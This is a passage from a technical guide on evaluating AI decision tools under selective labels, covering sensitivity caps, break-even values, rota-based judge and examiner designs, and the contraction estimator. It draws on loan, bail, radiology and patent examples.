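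Guerdan and colleagues tried their method on about 48,000 synthetic records, which other researchers had released in place of real patients' data. Each record described a patient whom physicians had considered for a programme of extra care, using an algorithm's risk score to help them decide. Guerdan and colleagues asked whether the algorithm would do better alone. Physicians had enrolled only about 1% of the patients, and with 99% of the outcomes missing, the intervals were too wide to be informative without strong assumptions. The researchers therefore kept all 452 enrolled patients and a random 2,000 of the others, which raised the enrolment rate to about 18%. They also capped how much unrecorded information could matter at 1.2, a fairly strict value for the kind of limit described below.

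With those changes, the algorithm alone was right about a smaller share of the patients it left out than the physicians and algorithm together were. The regret interval excluded zero for every group except white patients under 65, while intervals from separate ranges excluded zero only for patients aged 65 and over. Whether an evaluator can reach a conclusion can therefore depend on the method. The test is poor evidence about the care programme itself, because the researchers had to make enrolment far more common than it was, and they say their findings are not conclusive.

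### Limiting how risky the refused cases can be

The worst case in the loan example has all 100 disputed applicants defaulting, which few lenders would believe. A sensitivity model excludes such extremes by capping how much riskier refused cases can be than accepted cases with the same recorded features. In the version that Rambachan and colleagues use for loans, the cap is a multiple, written Γ:

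P(Y = 1 | D = 0, X) ≤ Γ × P(Y = 1 | D = 1, X)

A cap of 1.5 means that a refused applicant is at most 1.5 times as likely to default as an accepted applicant whose file looks the same. The evaluator can also set a lower limit. Rambachan and colleagues assume that refused applicants are at least as risky as similar accepted ones (a lower limit of 1), which is reasonable if loan officers have any skill. Adding a cap of 1 makes the two groups equally risky, which is selection on observables, the assumption that unrecorded information makes no difference. With neither limit, the evaluator has to use the worst case.

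To apply a cap to the loan example, we need to know how often similar accepted applicants defaulted. The AI uses only the recorded features, so it makes the same decision on identical files. Any accepted applicant whose file matches one of the disputed 100 must therefore be among the 700 whom both approved. Suppose 8% of these matching applicants defaulted, compared with 3% of the 700 as a whole, because the officer tended to refuse people who looked riskier on paper. A cap of 2 then allows at most 16 defaults among the disputed 100, and a cap of 3 allows at most 24.

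| Assumption | x | AI's defaults (officer: 40) | AI's errors minus officer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1 | 8 | 29 | −22 |
| Cap of 2 | 8 to 16 | 29 to 37 | −22 to −6 |
| Cap of 3 | 8 to 24 | 29 to 45 | −22 to +10 |
| No limits | 0 to 100 | 21 to 121 | −38 to +162 |

With a cap of 2 the AI is safer than the officer, and with a cap of 3 the comparison is undecided.

Researchers define caps differently, so a cap of 2 may not mean the same thing in two studies. Mansouri caps the odds, which are the number of bad outcomes for each good one. A cap of 2 on the odds would allow 14.8 defaults among the disputed 100 rather than 16, and a cap of 3 would allow 20.7 rather than 24. Capping the odds never produces an impossible rate. If similar accepted cases fail 60% of the time, doubling the rate gives 120%, but doubling the odds gives 75%. Other models limit how strongly the unrecorded information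 could have swayed the human's decision. Rambachan and colleagues find such limits hard to reason about when judges or doctors made the decisions years ago, but they show how to convert several of these models into limits on the outcome.

*Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2020) used data on 165,000 non-violent criminal cases from a large American city to evaluate a simple rule for releasing defendants without bail, based only on age and previous missed court dates. It estimated that the rule would release 79% of defendants, compared with the judges' 69%, while the share who missed court would fall from 13.3% to 13.0%. The paper then supposed that judges had noticed a trait missing from the data, such as whether a defendant was sympathetic, and limited how much that trait could affect release and missing court. If the trait doubled the odds of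 release and could double or halve the odds of missing court, the estimated share who missed court typically varied by half a percentage point. If it tripled the odds instead, the estimate varied by about one point.

Jung and colleagues consider their conclusions robust, which is fair for the increase in releases because they could count it by applying the rule to old cases. But court attendance improved by only 0.3 points, so a hidden trait of the milder kind could eliminate that gain. The safer claim is that the rule would release many more people with about the same rate of missed court dates.

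### Choosing a cap

A cap should reflect what the human could have known that the records leave out. A value near 1 may be justified if officers approve loans from the file alone, but it may need to be much higher if they interview applicants. In the earlier example, applicants who seemed evasive were four times as likely to default as others with identical files, so a cap of 2 would have been too low. Evaluators can use several kinds of evidence to choose the cap.

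A related outcome may be available for everyone, even when the main one is not. A lender may not know whether a refused applicant would have repaid its loan, but it may know whether the same person defaulted on a credit card. Rambachan and colleagues show how to use such information to limit the range of the missing outcomes, by assuming that the two outcomes agree as often for refused applicants as for accepted ones. Suppose they agree for 95% of accepted applicants, and 12 of the disputed 100 defaulted on a card. If the assumption holds, the number who would have defaulted on the loan differs from 12 by at most 5, so x is between 7 and 17, and the AI is safer. The assumption could fail if the officer had refused people because they were about to lose their jobs, since they might keep up small card payments but not a large loan.

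Another approach is to compare the unrecorded information with something on file. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) describes how to leave out one recorded feature at a time and measure how much it contributed to the outcome, the selection of cases and the final estimate. The evaluator can then ask whether a hidden factor could plausibly matter more than a recorded one, such as income. In the loan example, matching without applicants' repayment history might predict 5 defaults among the disputed 100, instead of the 8 predicted with it, a difference of a factor of 1.6. For the AI to be worse than the officer, what the officer learned in the interview would have to make a difference of a factor of about 2.4. That would be surprising if the file already holds the best predictors of default, but less so if it holds only an income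 and a postcode.

The most convincing evidence is to recover some of the missing outcomes. This is possible when an outcome occurred but never reached the evaluator's records. Mansouri gives the example of patients who had later treatment at a hospital outside the network being studied. It pays to choose carefully which outcomes to look for. Mansouri's method gives priority to cases where the outcome is most uncertain and would change the measured loss most, relative to the cost of finding it. In tests on loans with known repayments, he hid some of the outcomes and then recovered about 16% of the hidden ones. This removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty when he chose the cases by this method and 16% when he chose them at random. (The measure was based on a model's largest errors rather than its average error.)

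In the loan example, only the 100 disputed applications are worth following up, because the outcomes of those that both the AI and the human refused cancel out. Suppose 50 of the disputed applicants got a similar loan elsewhere and 6 of them defaulted. With no cap on the other 50, x could still be as high as 56. With a cap of 3, at most 12 of them would default, so x is at most 18 and the AI comes out just ahead, whereas the same cap left the comparison undecided before this check. But the 50 who never got a loan may be people every lender turned down, so a cap that was reasonable for the whole 100 may be too low for them.

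Finally, lenders and courts that assign cases by rota can get tighter bounds by comparing strict and lenient decision makers.

### Reporting the break-even cap

The main objection to using a cap is that the records cannot show whether it is correct. The loan officer's records would look the same whether the disputed applicants were two or five times as risky as their lookalikes. An evaluator can therefore choose a cap to suit the result they want, such as 2 to favor the AI or 3 to leave the matter open. A cap that is too low also gives a misleadingly precise answer. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues set a cap of 1.4 and varied the true difference between refused and accepted cases. Their intervals contained the right answer when the true difference was within the cap and missed it otherwise.

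Evaluators can avoid picking a value by reporting the cap at which the verdict changes. In the loan example, this is 19 ÷ 8, or about 2.4. Evaluators would report that the AI causes fewer defaults unless the disputed applicants were more than 2.4 times as likely to default as accepted applicants with the same file. A credit manager can then accept the AI if they think interviews reveal little, or reject it if they think interviews reveal a great deal. Managers who disagree can look for evidence on that specific question. In their bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues similarly varied the assumed risk of jailed defendants, up to a worst case.

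Rambachan and colleagues report a break-even cap for a credit score, using 372,346 loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had funded about a third of them. Among funded applications, the score's mean squared error (the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome) was 0.169 for people with below-median incomes and 0.136 for those above. With a cap below 1.69, the score was less accurate for the poorer group whatever missing outcomes the cap allowed. At higher caps the two groups' ranges overlapped, so the difference might not hold for all applicants. Overall, a cap of 2 put the score's error between 0.138 and 0.182, compared with 0.143 for funded loans alone.

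Each conclusion has its own break-even cap, even when it is drawn from the same data as another. When Rambachan and colleagues compared the two income groups by AUC instead, the small difference between them was no longer certain at a cap of 1.25. The break-even cap also depends on the method of calculation. In one of Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, the regret interval supported a conclusion up to a cap of 2.3, while separate ranges supported it only up to 1.4. Someone who saw only the lower figure would think the result much more fragile than it was.

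Chance adds to the uncertainty if the lender wants to know about future applicants, because the 100 loans that only the officer approved, 19 of which defaulted, are just a sample. A 95% confidence interval for their default rate runs from about 13% to 28%. Even if the 8% rate for lookalikes were exact, the break-even cap could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 3.5, so reporting only "2.4" makes the result look more certain than it is.

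Some data can cast doubt on a cap, so the objection is also too strong in one respect. If 15 of the 50 disputed applicants with loans elsewhere had defaulted, a rate of 30%, a cap of 3 would look too low, since it allows only 24%. Jung and colleagues ran another check by estimating the results of their release rule separately from each judge's cases. Some judges agreed with the rule in nearly 80% of cases, so most of the outcomes needed for the estimate were on record. For other judges, the researchers had to fill in many more. If judges had been acting on important unrecorded information, the estimates should have drifted as more outcomes were filled in. Instead, the estimated share of defendants who would miss court stayed at roughly 12% to 14%. This makes large errors less likely, but a two-point spread is too wide to confirm a 0.3-point improvement. The check assumes that the judges received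 similar defendants, since a judge with easier cases would have fewer missed court dates under any rule.

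## Using the near-random assignment of cases to people

The bounds in the loan example were wide because one officer made every decision, so nobody lent to the applicants that officer refused. If two officers take applications in turn, each gets a similar mix of applicants, and the more lenient officer will lend to some of the kind the stricter one refuses. Their repayments show how the people the stricter officer refused would have repaid as a group, though not individually. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, found at least 136 studies that use quasi-random assignment in this way, on subjects from bankruptcy to foster care.

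### The marginal failure rate

Suppose a rota gives two reviewers 1,000 cases each.

| Reviewer | Accepted | Failures | Failures per accepted case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Strict | 800 | 64 | 8% |

The strict reviewer refused 100 more cases and had 26 fewer failures. If the caseloads are alike, the extra 100 refusals prevented those 26 failures. Cases that the lenient reviewer would accept and the strict one would refuse are called marginal cases, and their failure rate here is 26%. Applying the strict reviewer's 8% failure rate to them would give an estimate of 8 failures instead of 26.

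To write this in symbols, let Z be the reviewer who gets the case, L or S. D(L) and D(S) are the decisions that each reviewer would make on it, and Y(L) and Y(S) are the outcomes that would follow if each accepted it. W is the time and place. The calculation needs four conditions:

| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Within a time and place, assignment is unrelated to risk | Given W, Z is independent of D(L), D(S), Y(L) and Y(S) |
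| The reviewers differ in leniency | P(D(L) = 1) > P(D(S) = 1) |
| The reviewer affects the outcome only through the decision | Y(L) = Y(S) = Y for every case |
| Whoever the lenient reviewer refuses, the strict one refuses too (monotonicity) | D(L) ≥ D(S) for every case |

Because assignment is unrelated to risk, each reviewer's recorded failures estimate what that reviewer would produce on everyone's cases. Cases that both accept add the same number of failures to each side, so they cancel when we subtract:

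P(R = 1 | Z = L) − P(R = 1 | Z = S) = P(D(L) = 1, D(S) = 0, Y = 1) − P(D(L) = 0, D(S) = 1, Y = 1)

Monotonicity makes the last term zero, because there are no cases that only the strict reviewer accepts. For the same reason, the gap in acceptance rates equals the share of marginal cases. Dividing one by the other gives

P(Y = 1 | D(L) = 1, D(S) = 0) = (0.090 − 0.064) / (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.26

Economists call Z an instrumental variable: something that changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome.

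The 26% applies only to marginal cases. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, prove that the same ratio gives the failure rate of all cases only if, among cases with the same recorded features, the reviewers' difference in leniency is uncorrelated with risk. They consider this assumption too strong for most uses, and the example shows why. A 26% failure rate across all cases would mean 260 failures per 1,000, but the lenient reviewer saw 90 failures and refused only 100 people, so there can be at most 190.

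### Judging an AI with two reviewers' records

An evaluator can run the AI on all 2,000 old files and split the table by the AI's answers. Suppose the AI would approve 850 of each reviewer's 1,000 cases.

| AI's decision | Lenient: accepted (failed) | Strict: accepted (failed) | Marginal failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve 850 | 820 (60) | 750 (46) | 14 / 70 = 20% |
| Refuse 150 | 80 (30) | 50 (18) | 12 / 30 = 40% |

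Among cases people disagree on, those the AI would refuse fail twice as often as those it would approve. This is evidence about decisions, which a high AUC on accepted cases could not provide.

The two sets of records also narrow the worst-case bounds. Based on the strict reviewer's files alone, the AI would cause between 46 and 146 failures per 1,000 cases, because 100 of its approvals have no recorded outcome. The lenient reviewer's files leave only 30 outcomes unknown, which gives a range of 60 to 90. Since the caseloads are alike, the true number must lie in both ranges, so it is between 60 and 90. Even in the worst case, the AI causes no more failures than the lenient reviewer, though it also approves 50 fewer people. It could cause more or fewer failures than the strict reviewer, who causes 64. Chen and colleagues derive such bounds for any number of reviewers.

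These bounds don't need monotonicity, which makes them a useful fallback if that condition fails.

### Is assignment really unrelated to risk?

The usual way to test whether cases were assigned nearly at random is a balance check, which compares features recorded before the assignment, such as age or claim size, across strict and lenient reviewers. Chyn and colleagues did this for 91,282 weekend bail hearings in Miami-Dade County, where 146 judges sat by rota. The defendants whom judges released differed considerably from those they detained, with 43% having a prior offence compared with 63%. But defendants' recorded features did not predict whether they had a lenient or strict judge (p = 0.21), as one would expect if the rota assigned cases nearly at random.

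Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, did the same for 32,514 first patent applications by American startups. Seven of eight features showed no significant imbalance at the 5% level, which is reassuring. But the most direct measure of an application's quality, whether the European Patent Office also approved it, was available for only 3,287 applications. The 95% interval for imbalance on that measure runs from about −40 to +43 percentage points, so the check could have missed a large imbalance in quality.

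The calculation magnifies small imbalances between caseloads. With 100 marginal cases, each failure that comes from a riskier caseload changes the estimated marginal failure rate by one percentage point. If 10 of the lenient reviewer's 90 failures occurred because that reviewer happened to get riskier cases, the true marginal failure rate is 16% rather than the estimated 26%, and no balance check on 2,000 cases would reliably detect an imbalance that small.

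When a check fails, it is often because the evaluator has pooled several rotas. A reviewer who works nights may get riskier cases than one who works days, even though the night rota is fair. Comparing people only within the same desk, shift type and month solves this, provided at least two people worked in each combination. The Miami study leaves out weekday hearings because a single judge handled them. If the imbalance persists within a single rota, somebody is probably choosing cases, and the evaluator should find out who and drop the affected periods. Adjusting for the features that look unbalanced is less safe, since whoever chose the cases may have relied on something that nobody recorded.

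### Are the differences in leniency large enough?

People doing the same job can differ a great deal. Chyn and colleagues cite a 1932 New Jersey study in which the harshest judge imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants and the most lenient 33.6%, although the court assigned cases at random. But even an obvious gap may be too small for this calculation. In the two-reviewer example, the gap is 10 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the marginal failure rate runs from about 2% to 50%. If each reviewer had 10,000 cases, it would run from about 18% to 34%.

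Adding reviewers brings in more data but also introduces a bias. If a reviewer has handled only ten cases, each case makes up a tenth of that reviewer's acceptance rate. An unusually safe application is likely to be accepted, which makes its reviewer look more lenient, so measured leniency becomes correlated with risk. This pulls the estimate towards the naive comparison of accepted and refused cases that the method was meant to replace. The remedy is to calculate the reviewer's leniency for each case from all their other cases. If the rota assigns whole shifts, the calculation has to leave out the whole shift, because cases that arrive together tend to be alike.

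The choice makes a big difference in the Miami data, where the question was how much release before trial lowers a defendant's chance of conviction:

| Method | Estimated change in conviction rate |
|---|---|
| Compare released and detained defendants | −23 points |
| Use judges' leniency, own case included | −27 points |
| Leave out the defendant's own case | −29 points |
| Leave out the whole shift | −43 points |

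The last estimate is the most credible but the least precise, with a 95% interval from −83 to −3. A narrow interval can be a sign of bias here, because the flaw that biases the estimate also makes it look more precise. In the patent data, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that the version with own cases included gave standard errors three to four times smaller than the corrected version.

Chyn and colleagues advise against reporting results only when the differences between reviewers pass a test of strength, for which many researchers require an F-statistic above 10. In their simulations of 100 judges with 100 defendants each, nearly half of the confidence intervals that passed the test missed the true effect when judges barely differed. They suggest checking only that people assigned to supposedly lenient judges were released more often. If reviewers hardly differ, an evaluator can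 collect more months of records or settle for the bounds.

### Does the reviewer change the outcome in other ways?

Chen and colleagues say that this condition holds automatically for selective labels, because the decision and the true outcome together determine what goes into the records. That is correct if the true outcome is fixed before the reviewer sees the case. But reviewers may also affect the outcome, as when a loan officer sets the repayment dates or a bail judge appoints a lawyer or gives a stern warning. Suppose the lenient reviewer phones accepted customers to remind them of a deadline, preventing 9 failures. Without the calls there would have been 99 failures, and the marginal failure rate would have been 35% instead of 26%. An AI that accepts the same people but never phones them would have the higher rate.

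Balance checks can't detect whether reviewers affect outcomes through anything besides their decisions, because those effects happen after cases are assigned. The evaluator has to list what else reviewers control and test whether lenient and strict reviewers handle those things differently. For patents, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest testing whether lenient examiners are also faster, because a quick answer may help a startup whether or not it gets the patent.

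If there are many reviewers and their other habits are unrelated to their leniency, the effects of those habits average out and the estimate is still valid, but it is biased if lenient reviewers are also the ones who phone customers. An evaluator who has recorded the calls can estimate the effects of acceptance and of a call together, though this generally requires assuming that a call helps every customer equally. Comparing only reviewers who never phone may be simpler.

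### Do reviewers rank cases the same way?

Monotonicity is the hardest condition to believe. It in effect requires all reviewers to rank the cases in the same order of risk and differ only in how much risk they accept. Patent examiners, for example, judge whether an invention is useful, new and non-obvious, and two examiners who weigh these differently will each approve something the other rejects.

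One way to check monotonicity is to split cases by type. If the lenient reviewer accepts more cases overall but fewer from new customers, the condition is false. Another is to compare reviewers with equal acceptance rates. If they rank cases the same way, they would accept the same cases, so their failure rates should differ only by chance. Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, in *Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (2023), turned this idea into a formal test of monotonicity and the previous condition together.

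The Miami rota fails that test at the 1% level, although it passed the balance check. Judges with similar release rates had conviction rates that differed by more than chance allows. The test can't show whether judges ranked defendants differently or influenced convictions in some other way. Chyn and colleagues rely instead on a weaker condition called average monotonicity: for each person, the judges who would release them must on average be at least as lenient as those who would not. Under this condition, the estimate is still a weighted average over the people judges disagree about, with no negative weights. As evidence for the condition, they show that supposedly lenient judges released more defendants in all seven subgroups they tried. But for defendants charged with violence, the estimated slope was only 0.07, with a standard error of 0.11, so that subgroup provides little support.

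With only two reviewers the weaker condition is no help, because it is then identical to the strict one.

Courts where several judges vote on the same case allow a direct test of monotonicity. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes a study by Henrik Sigstad of more than 2,900 such cases in five courts, including the US Supreme Court and an appeal court in São Paulo. Judges often broke monotonicity, but according to Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues the disagreements were too mild to bias estimates much. This result may not carry over to people who work alone, since judges on a panel hear the same arguments and can confer before they vote.

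### When reviewers differ in skill

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found a setting where the condition fails badly. They studied more than 4 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. A radiologist read each X-ray and decided whether the patient had pneumonia, and which radiologist read it depended largely on who was working. If a patient went home without a diagnosis and pneumonia turned up within ten days, the researchers counted a miss. Patients who were diagnosed were also treated, so nobody could tell which of them had been healthy. In the terms used for loans, sending a patient home is acceptance and a miss is a failure.

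Radiologists varied widely in how often they diagnosed pneumonia and how often they missed it. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. The same move in miss rates would raise the chance of a miss from 0.2% to 1.8%. Chan and co-authors found that radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more of it. If radiologists all ranked patients the same way, those who diagnosed more would miss less, as the strict reviewer in the example has fewer failures. Because they missed more, the ratio taken at face value would give marginal patients a negative chance of having pneumonia.

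Differences in skill explain this. A less skilled radiologist diagnoses pneumonia in some healthy people and misses it in some sick ones. Missing pneumonia is worse than treating someone needlessly, so a radiologist who is often unsure has good reason to diagnose it more often. The least skilled therefore tend to diagnose it most readily. Chan and co-authors modelled each radiologist's skill and threshold for diagnosis, and estimated that skill accounted for 39% of the variation in diagnosis decisions.

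The next table uses the two-reviewer example to show how this affects the ratio. In every row, the lenient reviewer accepts 900 cases, 90 of which fail, and the strict reviewer accepts 800. The rows differ only in the strict reviewer's skill.

| Strict reviewer's skill | Accepted only by lenient (failed) | Accepted only by strict (failed) | Strict reviewer's failures | Ratio | True failure rate of cases only the lenient one accepts |
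|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ranking as lenient | 100 (26) | 0 | 64 | 26% | 26% |
| Better | 150 (51) | 50 (11) | 50 | 40% | 34% |
| Worse | 150 (24) | 50 (14) | 80 | 10% | 16% |
| Much worse | 200 (20) | 100 (25) | 95 | −5% | 10% |

The bottom row resembles the radiologists, and an evaluator can at least tell from the impossible answer that something is wrong. The row above it is more dangerous because 10% is believable. An evaluator would conclude that the 150 people whom only the strict reviewer refused are no riskier than the lenient reviewer's usual customers. If an AI accepted all 150, the evaluator would expect 15 failures and get 24. When the strict reviewer is the better one, the error goes the other way and makes a lenient AI look worse than it is.

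An employer can test for this more directly than most researchers can. It can give the same 200 old files to both reviewers, without telling either what the other decided, and count the cases that the strict one accepts and the lenient one refuses. There should be none under monotonicity, and about 10 in the "worse" row. A few reversals prove little, because people don't always decide the same file the same way twice. Mixing in some files that each reviewer has already seen helps show how often that happens.

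If skill does vary, the ratio can still work among reviewers of equal skill, or where skill is unrelated to leniency, though Chyn and colleagues point out that this is a more restrictive assumption than average monotonicity. Audit scores may help find such a group, as long as the auditors didn't score reviewers only on cases they had accepted. Otherwise the evaluator should use the bounds instead. The earlier range of 60 to 90 failures for the AI doesn't depend on anyone's skill.

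### Queues, rotas and claims desks

Offices often assign cases almost at random without intending to. The US patent office first sorts applications by technology. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that many of its units then allocate them by the last digit of the serial number, while others give each one to the first examiner who is free. A refund queue that offers each request to the next available clerk and a claims desk that divides files by policy number work the same way. An on-call rota for computer alerts can also qualify. An alert that the engineer dismisses may turn into an outage, but an engineer who steps in never learns whether the alert would have cleared by itself.

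How an assignment system works in practice matters more than what it is called. If clerks can skip requests they don't want, the queue no longer assigns cases almost at random. If they can pass requests to colleagues, the evaluator should group cases by the clerk who first received them, even if someone else closed them. An on-call engineer gets every alert in a shift, so a year of weekly shifts provides only 52 random draws, even if there were thousands of alerts.

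The ratio also only works when the decision is to accept or refuse, so it does not work for support tickets, whose outcomes depend on who handles them. The rota is still useful there because it gives every worker a comparable caseload, which makes their average failure rate a fair human baseline for the tickets in that queue.

Skill-based routing, in which software sends each case to the person who seems best suited to it, removes the near-random assignment this method depends on. Suppose the strict reviewer is known for spotting fraud, so the software moves 20 fraudulent cases from the lenient reviewer to the strict one in exchange for 20 sound ones. The lenient reviewer would have accepted 10 of the fraudulent cases, and the strict one accepts 6. Both accept every sound case. The lenient reviewer now has 80 failures among 910 accepted cases, and the strict one has 70 among 786. The ratio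 of extra failures to extra acceptances therefore falls from 26% to 8%, even though neither reviewer has changed and the software has moved only 2% of the cases.

Routing cases by broad category interferes less with the comparison. If the software sends all travel claims to one team and a rota divides them among its members, the evaluator can compare people within each team, as the patent studies do. But the evaluator has nobody to compare if each category has its own specialist. Software that scores each case and picks the best match from the whole staff also prevents the comparison, unless it breaks ties by availability and records who was tied.

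A company that plans to bring in an agent should therefore save its old assignment logs before it changes the routing. The logs should show when each case arrived, who was on duty, who received it first and the rule used to assign it. If skill-based routing is already running, the company can send a small share of cases, perhaps one in twenty, to the next free person regardless of skill. At 10,000 cases a month, that would yield 6,000 usable cases in a year. This is enough to check bounds but, with a 10-point gap in leniency, too few to estimate a marginal failure rate precisely.

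## The contraction estimator and its use on New York bail judges

When reviewers get similar caseloads, an evaluator can take the cases that a lenient reviewer accepted, let the AI refuse the riskiest of them, and count the failures among the rest. The outcomes of these cases are on record because the reviewer accepted all of them. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced this method, called contraction, and tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

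### Contraction step by step

The evaluator needs to know who handled each case and what risk score the AI gives it. The AI must not have learned from these cases, or its scores will look better than they are.

1. Find the reviewer with the highest acceptance rate and take that person's whole caseload.
2. Set aside the cases that the reviewer refused. They stay refused.
3. Sort the accepted cases by the AI's predicted risk.
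4. Choose a target acceptance rate, usually that of a stricter reviewer, and remove the riskiest accepted cases until the rate falls to the target.
5. Count the failures among the cases that remain, and divide by the whole caseload, including the refusals.

If the reviewer had N cases and accepted A of them, and the target rate is r, step 4 removes A − rN cases. In the earlier example, the lenient reviewer accepted 900 of 1,000 cases and the target is the strict reviewer's rate of 80%, so the AI removes 900 − 800 = 100 cases. If 40 of those 100 had failed, the lenient reviewer's 90 failures would fall to 50.

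| Who decides | Accepted | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 900 | 90 | 9.0% |
| Lenient reviewer, then 100 removed at random | 800 | 80 | 8.0% |
| Strict reviewer | 800 | 64 | 6.4% |
| Lenient reviewer, then the AI's 100 riskiest removed | 800 | 50 | 5.0% |

The random row serves as a baseline because any extra refusal tends to lower the failure count. Removing 100 cases at random would prevent about 10 failures. The strict reviewer's extra refusals prevented 26, and the AI's prevented 40.

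An AI that answers only yes or no can still be tested, but only at one acceptance rate. In the earlier table, the AI would have refused 80 of the 900 cases the lenient reviewer accepted, and 30 of those 80 failed. Removing all 80 leaves 820 accepted cases and 60 failures. No reviewer accepted exactly 82% of cases, but the strict reviewer accepted fewer and had 64 failures, so the lenient reviewer and the AI together accept more cases with fewer failures.

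### Whose refusals are they?

The 5.0% applies to a two-stage process in which the lenient reviewer refuses 100 people and the AI refuses 100 more. It is the right figure if the firm plans to work that way, as long as the caseloads are alike and reviewers affect outcomes only through their decisions. Contraction doesn't require reviewers to rank cases in the same order, so it still works where monotonicity fails and the marginal failure rate is misleading.

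If the firm plans to dismiss the reviewer, the AI will also have to decide about the 100 people the reviewer refused. To accept 800 of the 1,000 on its own, it must refuse 200. Suppose the lenient reviewer also refused 80 of those. The other 120 come from the people the reviewer accepted, which is 20 more than contraction removed. The AI also accepts the other 20 people the reviewer refused, whose outcomes nobody knows. If 4 of the extra 20 it removes had failed, its known failures drop from 50 to 46. The 20 people with unknown outcomes could add 0 to 20 failures, so the AI alone would cause between 46 and 66. The strict reviewer caused 64, so the AI is probably better, but we can no longer prove it from the records.

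This gives a general limit on the error. Let l be the lenient reviewer's acceptance rate, and let a be the share of that reviewer's refusals that the AI would also make when working alone at the target rate. The AI alone would then accept (1 − a)(1 − l)N people with no recorded outcome, and contraction fills their places with the same number of people from the accepted pile. So

|failure rate of the AI alone − contraction estimate| ≤ (1 − a)(1 − l)

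In the example, a is 0.8 and l is 0.9, so the estimate can be wrong by at most 2 percentage points. Contraction is exact if the AI would refuse everyone the lenient reviewer refused, and nearly exact if the lenient reviewer refused hardly anyone, because the estimate then relies on few human refusals. Evaluators should always report this limit, since they can calculate a by running the AI on the refused files.

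### Where contraction breaks down

Contraction cannot estimate how the AI would perform at acceptance rates above that of the most lenient reviewer. If that reviewer accepts fewer than 95% of cases, testing the AI at 95% would require outcomes for people the reviewer turned away. This is a problem for a firm that wants an agent because its staff refuse too many good customers.

A shortage of people at stricter acceptance rates is less serious, because the AI's failure rate at any lower acceptance rate can be estimated from the most lenient judge's cases alone. In *A Causal Approach for Selective Labels*, Mathioudakis describes contraction as repeatedly cutting the cases one judge accepted to the number that the next stricter judge accepted, and objects that the data must include judges at each rate of interest. That requirement applies only to the human side of the comparison, which needs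 a person who works at the rate being compared.

The AI's lead of 1.4 percentage points over the strict reviewer could be due to chance. With 1,000 cases each, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to +3.4; with 10,000 each, it would run from 0.8 to 2.0. The most lenient reviewer may have handled few cases, and choosing that person can also bias the comparison. Suppose 20 reviewers would each accept 85% of cases in the long run. If each has seen only 200, the highest observed acceptance rate will typically be about 90%, and it will belong to someone who happened to get easy cases. Contraction then starts from an unusually safe caseload and makes the AI look safer than it is. The evaluator can avoid this by using half of the months to find out who is lenient and the other half for the contraction.

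Pooling several lenient reviewers reduces the noise. Johnson (2018), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, asks whether an evaluator who lowers the target should stay with the most lenient reviewer or pool everyone more lenient than the target. Pooling a fixed group seems better. If the group grows as the target falls, the AI starts from a different set of human refusals at each point, and the curve reflects changes in both the AI's performance and the group of reviewers.

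Johnson also lists a condition that balance checks cannot establish. Reviewers must differ in leniency but not in how well they read unrecorded information. Suppose 60 of the 100 people refused by the lenient reviewer would have failed, because the reviewer is good at spotting liars in interviews. A less perceptive colleague might refuse 100 people of whom only 20 would have failed. The colleague's 900 accepted cases would then include 130 failures instead of 90, and the extra 40 would have ordinary-looking files. If those 40 were spread evenly through the AI's ranking, removing the 100 riskiest cases would remove about 44 failures and leave 86. The same AI's estimated failure rate would rise from 5.0%, well below the strict reviewer's rate, to 8.6%, well above it.

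### New York's bail judges

Kleinberg and colleagues used contraction to compare an algorithm with judges in New York City. After an arrest, a judge decided whether the defendant would wait for trial at home or in jail. State law told judges to consider only whether the person would return to court, so a single outcome, failure to appear, covered what the judges were officially trying to predict. (Judges could also set a sum of money as bail. The study counted defendants who couldn't pay it as jailed.)

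The records covered arrests from November 2008 to November 2013 and included 758,027 defendants who had a bail decision. Kleinberg and colleagues set aside 203,338 of these cases for a final check and trained an algorithm on part of the rest. The algorithm added together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including earlier failures to appear, but did not use race. The judges had the same facts, saw the defendant in person, and received a recommendation based on a six-item checklist, so the human baseline was a judge who already had a simple tool.

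Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. Among the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm ranked riskiest, judges released 48.5%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. These releases may have been mistakes, or the judges may have known about the risk and accepted it because they considered jail so harmful.

If all judges see the risks correctly and differ only in how much risk they tolerate, the additional defendants a stricter judge jails should be the riskiest of those a lenient judge would release. Kleinberg and colleagues could check whether strict judges did this, provided that both kinds of judge got similar defendants.

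New York did not assign cases to judges at random, so Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges only within the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week. They argued that defendants at one courthouse on different Mondays in February 2009, for example, should be similar whichever judge was on the bench. The researchers kept the 577 groups that had at least five judges, which held 313,601 cases, and sorted each group's cases into fifths by the judge's release rate.

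To test the assumption, they combined each defendant's recorded features into one predicted risk of failing to appear and measured how much it varied across the fifths. They then randomly shuffled the fifths 1,000 times within each group to see how much variation chance would produce. If lenient judges had been getting safer defendants, the real variation would often have exceeded nearly all the shuffled results, but it did so no more often than chance would predict. The result was the same in each borough and in separate tests on high-risk defendants.

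One remaining weakness is that the study did not leave out a defendant's own case when it measured the judge's release rate. The groups averaged 543 cases among at least five judges, so an average group had at most about 109 cases per judge. With so few cases, chance moves a release rate by 4 percentage points or more.

### Whom the stricter judges jailed

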